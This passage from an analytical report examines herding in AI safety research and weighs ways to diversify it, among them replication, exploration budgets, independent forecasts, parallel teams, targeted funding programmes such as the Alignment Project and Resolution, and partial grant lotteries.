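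Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. They argue that companies have little reason to publicise harm done by their own products. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk uses and problems such as medicine, finance and misinformation, but the universities' share was hardly higher, at 6%. Universities have no commercial products to protect, so commercial incentives can't be the whole explanation. Strauss and colleagues also blame a lack of data, since outsiders rarely see how people use commercial models.

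Some approaches are also easier to study and publish. A university can do interpretability research on a small open model, and the results seldom help attackers. Free tools made sparse autoencoders particularly easy to study. For the year to November 2025, Arb Research listed 44 papers and posts on them and related methods, more than on any other agenda except red-teaming. DeepMind had made sparse autoencoders a lower priority in March 2025, but some of the listed work must have been under way by then.

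Approaches may also be popular because they are promising. Dividing work evenly among 11 approaches would be wasteful if some had almost no chance of working. In the earlier example of six teams and two approaches, the best split was four and two. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic in the conference survey from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. So the field is not stuck on one topic, although researchers may have moved to the next one together.

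Paper counts are not enough to tell these explanations apart. Evidence of what researchers knew when they chose a topic exists for only a few cases, such as sparse autoencoders.

### When similar models help safety

Frontier laboratories build Transformers, train them on similar text, and sell them for similar purposes. This similarity may be good for safety, even if herding caused it.

Suppose each design has a 10% chance of being dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe, independently of the others. If four laboratories use four different designs, there is a 34% chance that at least one is that dangerous. If they all use the same design, the chance is 10%. With a shared design, safety researchers also have only one kind of model to understand, so a method that works at one laboratory has a good chance of working at the others.

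The case for similarity is strongest for disasters that a single dangerous model could cause. For lesser harms, variety has an advantage, because researchers can compare models with and without a flaw to find its cause, and customers can switch to a model without it, although few such models were available in the case of sycophancy.

The argument also concerns similar models rather than similar safety methods. Four laboratories could use the same model design and still test it with methods that rely on different premises. In July 2025, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute backed a joint paper on monitoring the reasoning that models write out. All three companies can use this method because their models reason in words, but it would fail at all three if they adopted a new training technique that made the written reasoning unreliable.

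## Ways to diversify and what they cost

A laboratory can try to reduce herding by checking a popular result before building on it, or by paying some of its researchers to try something else. Funders can do both across the field. Both measures cost money or time, and most of the evidence that they work comes from simulations or other sciences.

### Testing a result before building on it

Suppose a research programme costs 100 and returns 150 if a published result holds, which is 70% likely, and nothing if it doesn't. A laboratory that commits at once has an expected gain of 0.7 × 150 − 100 = 5. If it first pays 5 for a replication that settles the question, it spends the 100 only when the result holds, so its expected gain is 0.7 × (150 − 100) − 5 = 30. Testing first is better unless the delay costs more than 25.

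| Chance that the result holds | Gain from committing at once | Gain from testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | 20 |
| 70% | 5 | 30 |
| 90% | 35 | 40 |
| 95% | 42.5 | 42.5 |
| 99% | 48.5 | 44.5 |

A laboratory would turn down a programme with even odds of success if it couldn't test the idea first, but with a test the programme is worth 20. Cheap tests can therefore show that an unfashionable idea is worth pursuing, as well as that a popular one is weak. Even an imperfect test can help. A replication that gives the right answer 90% of the time raises the expected gain from 5 to 23.5, and any accuracy above about 62% is better than committing at once.

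Delay is a serious objection in a race, but a laboratory can avoid it by starting the programme while the replication runs. If it spends 20 of the 100 in that time and stops if the result fails to replicate, it wastes 20 in 30% of cases, and the expected gain falls from 30 to 24.

This works only if the laboratory actually stops the programme, which by then has staff, a budget and a manager whose reputation depends on it. A stopping rule agreed in advance, such as moving the team if the method hasn't beaten a named alternative by a certain date, makes it harder to argue for another few months. It also helps a research director justify dropping a method that every rival still uses. There is little direct evidence on how well such rules work in AI research, and setting the date too early would end work on methods that need more time.

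Drug companies have good reason to test first. *Embedding data provenance into the Learning Health System to facilitate reproducible research* reports that a team at Bayer checked 67 academic papers before putting resources into the findings and could replicate only 25% of them. Scientists at Amgen could robustly replicate 6 of 53 cancer studies. At Bayer's rate, the laboratory in the example would lose 62.5 on average by committing immediately and gain 7.5 by testing first. AI results may replicate more often, in which case testing adds less.

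Replication also has a free-rider problem. If five laboratories face the choice in the example and one of them publishes a replication, the five together end up 145 better off than if all had committed at once. But the laboratory that paid for the replication ends up with 30 and each of the others with 35, so each would rather wait for another to pay. A laboratory that finds a popular result to be wrong may also prefer to let its rivals go on wasting money. These are good reasons for an outside funder to pay for replications.

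In 2016 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) told eight groups of biologists that they would each get a few million dollars, and that an independent "shadow team" would try to reproduce their results. Raphael, Sheehan and Vora, in *A controlled trial for reproducibility*, report that each shadow team had three to five researchers and that the checking took 3–8% of the programme's funds. One team needed equipment worth $200,000. The three consider the money well spent, though they helped to run the programme. Under DARPA's rules, quoted in *Efforts to enhance reproducibility in a human performance research project*, the checkers must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the people they check.

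Replication can cost more than planned. In a large cancer biology project, unexpected obstacles raised the final cost to about $53,000 per experiment. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* suggests that this is still modest compared with what other researchers lose by building on a finding that doesn't replicate.

### Making checks cheaper

Much of the work of checking a result is reconstructing what the original researchers did. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues found that analysts who had the original data but no code at least approximately reproduced the published result for 73% of papers, about twice the rate for those who had to rebuild the data. The two groups contained only 22 and 40 papers, and researchers who share their data may also be more careful.

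Even when data are shared and a result can be reproduced, it can still depend on the choice of analysis. In a mass reproduction of papers from journals with data-sharing policies, Brodeur (2026) reports that more than 85% of claims were reproducible. But when the reproduction teams tried other reasonable analyses, only 72% of the statistically significant estimates stayed significant and in the same direction.

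A useful first step for AI laboratories would be to release the measurements behind their scaling laws. Epoch AI had to read DeepMind's measurements from a chart before it could find the error in the Chinchilla formula. Li and colleagues propose a checklist for scaling-law papers that covers the formula, the training runs, the data taken from them and the fitting method. Of the 51 papers they surveyed, 23 didn't describe how the researchers fitted the law, and 15 didn't explain how they counted parameters or training compute. Counting these incorrectly was one of the main mistakes in the 2020 rule. Releasing measurements from small runs would help rivals, though less than releasing a model would.

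A laboratory that won't publish can have a second team inside the company repeat the analysis. *Internal replication of computational workflows in scientific research* recommends this because outside checks often come too late. It cites a well-known social science study that was retracted over a coding error after its lead investigator had received millions of dollars in funding based largely on the study.

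Comparing a new method with a strong, simple alternative takes even fewer resources. DeepMind's team compared sparse autoencoders with a linear probe, but only after several laboratories had spent more than a year refining the autoencoders. The comparison has to match the method's purpose, or it may lead a laboratory to abandon a tool that is useful for something else. A laboratory could reasonably let a small team explore without such a comparison and require one before the team grows.

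### Keeping judgements independent

When several teams discuss a new method in a meeting, the first speaker may sway the rest. A research director can instead ask each team to write down how likely the method is to beat the current one, and why, before seeing the other teams' views. If five teams judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority will be wrong 16% of the time. If they speak in turn and follow one another as in the cascade model, the majority will be wrong 25% of the time. Writing the forecasts takes perhaps an hour, and the director can score them later to learn whose judgement to trust. But the forecasts are not independent if the teams all ask the same AI model.

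Reviewers at machine-learning conferences also write their reviews before they discuss a paper. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first speaker still had too much influence. They chose 1,544 papers on which reviewers disagreed, and for each one randomly asked either the most or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion. The opening reviewers had given an average score of 4.03 out of 6 in the first group and 2.76 in the second. The conference accepted 21% of papers in the first group and 25% in the second. Herding would have made the first group's rate higher, and the difference was small enough to be chance.

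The trial doesn't prove that writing first prevents herding, because it had no comparison group of reviewers who skipped that step. Stelmakh and colleagues also describe a 1987 study in which people recorded their opinions before the discussion, yet the first solution proposed still predicted the group's decision better than those opinions did. But people chose when to speak, so forceful people may have both spoken first and won the argument.

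Discussion can also increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. In another study they cite, pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. A laboratory with only one group would see the consensus within that group and miss the disagreement that a second, separate group would reveal.

Parallel groups are most useful if they start from different premises. For example, one safety team could assume that a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, and another could look for methods that don't depend on that assumption. The separation can be temporary. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many ways of improving group decisions work by widening the search or slowing the spread of solutions while the group is still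 deciding. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopted any better solution they found could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one.

Keeping research groups separate slows progress at first, as Zollman's simulations of scientists showed. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) warn that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse can also prevent it from agreeing quickly on a theory that works. A laboratory with parallel groups must also pay for some work twice.

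### Reserving a share for exploration

Deciding how much to spend on an unproven approach is a bandit problem, named after the slot machines called one-armed bandits. A gambler knows what one machine pays on average but not what another pays. Playing the unknown machine may earn less now, but what the gambler learns can improve every later choice.

Suppose a laboratory's usual approach produces 10 units of progress a year. A new approach has a 25% chance of producing 20 a year and otherwise produces nothing, so on average it produces only 5. If the laboratory tries the new approach for a year, it will find out which is the case and can then use the better approach, for an average of 12.5 a year from then on. This is what it can expect in total:

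| Years left | Never explore | Everyone explores for one year | A tenth explores for one year | A tenth explores for four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 17.5 | 22 | – |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 34.5 | – |
| 5 | 50 | 55 | 59.5 | 50.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 117.5 | 122 | 113 |

The case for staying with the leading approach is stronger when less time is left. Moving everyone to the new approach is a mistake with two years left but clearly worthwhile with ten. So people who expect extremely capable AI within a couple of years have good reason to explore less than people who expect it in ten. But their estimate could be wrong, and researchers who always plan only two years ahead will never explore much.

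Reserving a tenth of the budget makes exploration much cheaper, as long as a tenth is enough to get an answer. The last column shows that if such a small team needs four years to get one and the laboratory has five years left, the laboratory gains almost nothing. A laboratory that splits its researchers equally among ten approaches may learn little about any of them, so it would do better to explore one or two at a time with teams large enough to finish.

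The right share is much harder to determine. *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (2018) simulated communities of scientists with four research strategies and found that a mixture did best overall, much as a diversified portfolio reduces an investor's risk. But the model doesn't show how much diversity is best, and it isn't specific to AI laboratories. A laboratory would also have to maintain a fixed share during large training runs. Google's pool of chip time for individual researchers, for example, shrinks when the company trains a large model.

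Exploration sometimes takes many years to succeed. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) gives the example of the long dispute over what causes peptic ulcers. Most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria were responsible after a large study in 1954 found none. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. A small group that had kept looking might have found the answer decades earlier. Such stories don't show how often exploration succeeds, because nobody tells them about ideas that were rightly abandoned.

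Reassigning researchers to a new approach is harder than reallocating money. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that highly specialised physicists tended to stay in their specialty, and that those who did shift tended to move towards areas where they already had collaborators. A laboratory may therefore have to move several colleagues together or hire people who already work on the new approach.

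### Paying for what companies neglect

A company is unlikely to spend even a generous exploration budget on safety work that does nothing for its products. Delaney and colleagues suggest that outside funders should ideally support different research from what the companies fund, to make the overall portfolio more varied.

The largest public attempt to diversify is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 its funding had reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, an average of about £450,000 each. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard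 AI development*.

The topics are quite different from those that dominate company papers. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another, trained to have as little agency as possible, checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to AI, including to what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which could make models easier to steer towards safer behaviour.

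Companies help pay for the fund. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also belong to the coalition. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the field needs "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" in case today's dominant methods fail, and that OpenAI's money does not influence which projects are chosen. Applicants may still be drawn to familiar ideas. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* welcomes projects outside its own list, but suggests looking for ideas in lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the non-profit Redwood Research.

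Projects that bring in economists or mathematicians may take longer to produce results. *Structural Diversity Drives Disruptive Scientific Innovation* (2026) argues that close-knit teams are more efficient at routine science because they already share a language, while teams that connect separate fields must first learn to understand each other. It speculates that this friction helps produce new ideas, and warns that funders who reward quick output may end up with only incremental research.

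Other funders have chosen a single neglected topic. Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on the safety of interacting AI systems, and in June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners offered up to $10 million for research on it. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) lists four priorities: realistic test environments, how groups of agents behave and fail, the security of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor agents already in use. Grants are capped at $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, is spreading support geographically through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* programme, which offers grants, computing and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

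In July 2026 the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving took almost the opposite approach and committed $160 million to one new non-profit, Resolution, for rigorous theory and experiments on alignment. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reports that the funder's chief executive called this its biggest grant for technical AI safety so far. Of the total, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* argues that small teams working at academic speed can't keep up with AI companies, but that a critical mass of researchers with plenty of compute might.

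The Alignment Project's sixty grants total £27 million, or about $36 million, and the single grant to Resolution is more than four times as large. Weighted by money, the 61 grants have an effective number of 1.5. But Resolution plans to work on several research areas, and it may add variety to the field as a whole because companies publish little theory of this kind. The risk is that one funder and one group of leaders could make the same mistake across all of those areas. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to decide on the grant.

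Experienced supervisors may be scarcer than money. The Alignment Project offered its grantees advice from AISI's alignment researchers. If each researcher can follow five projects closely, sixty projects need twelve researchers. Several of those researchers then left to found Resolution, which aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. AISI had planned a second round of grants for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year. It is unclear whether the departures were the reason, but sixty small projects and one large organisation compete for the same few experienced researchers.

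Funding neglected topics also risks funding weak ideas, since researchers may have had good reason to neglect them. Delaney and colleagues say that funders should not choose grants from their list of gaps alone, but should also consider how promising an approach is, whether the research could do harm, and whether they are well placed to support it. They still favour funding some approaches that are unlikely to succeed, particularly against dangers that no other approach addresses. But in the earlier example of three programmes with a shared premise, a new independent programme with only a 2% chance of success would have been a worse choice than the third programme.

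Different funders can share a weakness. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies, because it comes from their employees, the OpenAI Foundation and donors who have invested heavily in AI. If those companies lost most of their value, programmes based on different premises could lose funding at the same time. A commenter replied that safety funding would also matter less then.

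### Lotteries and unpublished failures

Expert panels tend to favor proposals that most of their members like, which can work against unusual ones. In a partial lottery, experts reject the proposals that aren't good enough, and winners are drawn at random from the rest. The British Academy, which funds research in the humanities and social sciences, has allocated its small grants this way since 2022, partly to reduce its assessors' work. About 60% of applicants pass the quality threshold. Applications have risen from around 600 a round to over 1,100, according to Research Information's *British Academy extends partial randomisation trial*.

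The lottery seems to have changed who applies. In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, Thomas, Barnett and Emond, one of whom works for the Academy, found a particularly large rise in applications from Asian and British Asian researchers. But a wider range of applicants doesn't necessarily bring a wider range of ideas. If 80% of the acceptable proposals use the fashionable method, then on average 80% of the winners will too. A lottery adds variety only if it persuades people with unusual ideas to apply, or if the panel would have turned those people down.

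Lotteries also make it possible to measure the effects of funding, because the winners and losers differ only by luck. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using one in 2013, and Barnett, Blakely and colleagues followed 88 applicants for an average of 3.8 years in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*. They compared people with and without grants, so the study can't show whether a lottery picks more original research than a panel does. For AI safety, a lottery among the Alignment Project's 101 shortlisted proposals would have been low-risk, since all had passed a first assessment. A lottery would make less sense for a grant of $160 million, where the funder needs to examine the people and the plan.

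Publishing failures also helps by showing how many people have already tried a method. If ten groups test a useless method and each has a 5% chance of a false success, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear to succeed. If only successes are published, readers will see that result and none of the failures. Journals still make this worse. The New York Times (2026) describes a researcher who could not replicate an earlier paper's results and whose own paper was rejected for lack of novelty.

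A null result is informative only if the test was good enough to have found an effect, so it needs to be reported in as much detail as a positive one. Writing it up takes time away from work that helps a researcher's career more. Companies also have a reason not to publish, because a rival that doesn't know about a failed experiment may spend money repeating it. DeepMind's team did publish its disappointing results on sparse autoencoders, but doing so gave away no obvious commercial advantage. Funders are in a better position to require publication, because they can make the last part of a grant conditional on a public account of what didn't work.

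### Who should try what

Laboratories could start with written forecasts, strong baselines and internal replication, which take little time compared with a large research programme and reveal nothing to rivals. Parallel teams and a protected exploration budget mainly suit large laboratories, because splitting a small safety team in two would leave each half too small to finish a project.

Funders are better suited than laboratories to support independent replication and work on neglected topics, since a laboratory would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Replication has the stronger record of the two, and programmes for neglected topics are too recent to judge by their results.

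The evidence is weakest for stopping rules, for any particular exploration share, and for lotteries as a way to get more varied research. Funders could test lotteries without spending more. A funder with a hundred good applications could have a panel award half of its grants, award the other half by lottery, and then ask people who don't know which set is which to compare how varied the two are.
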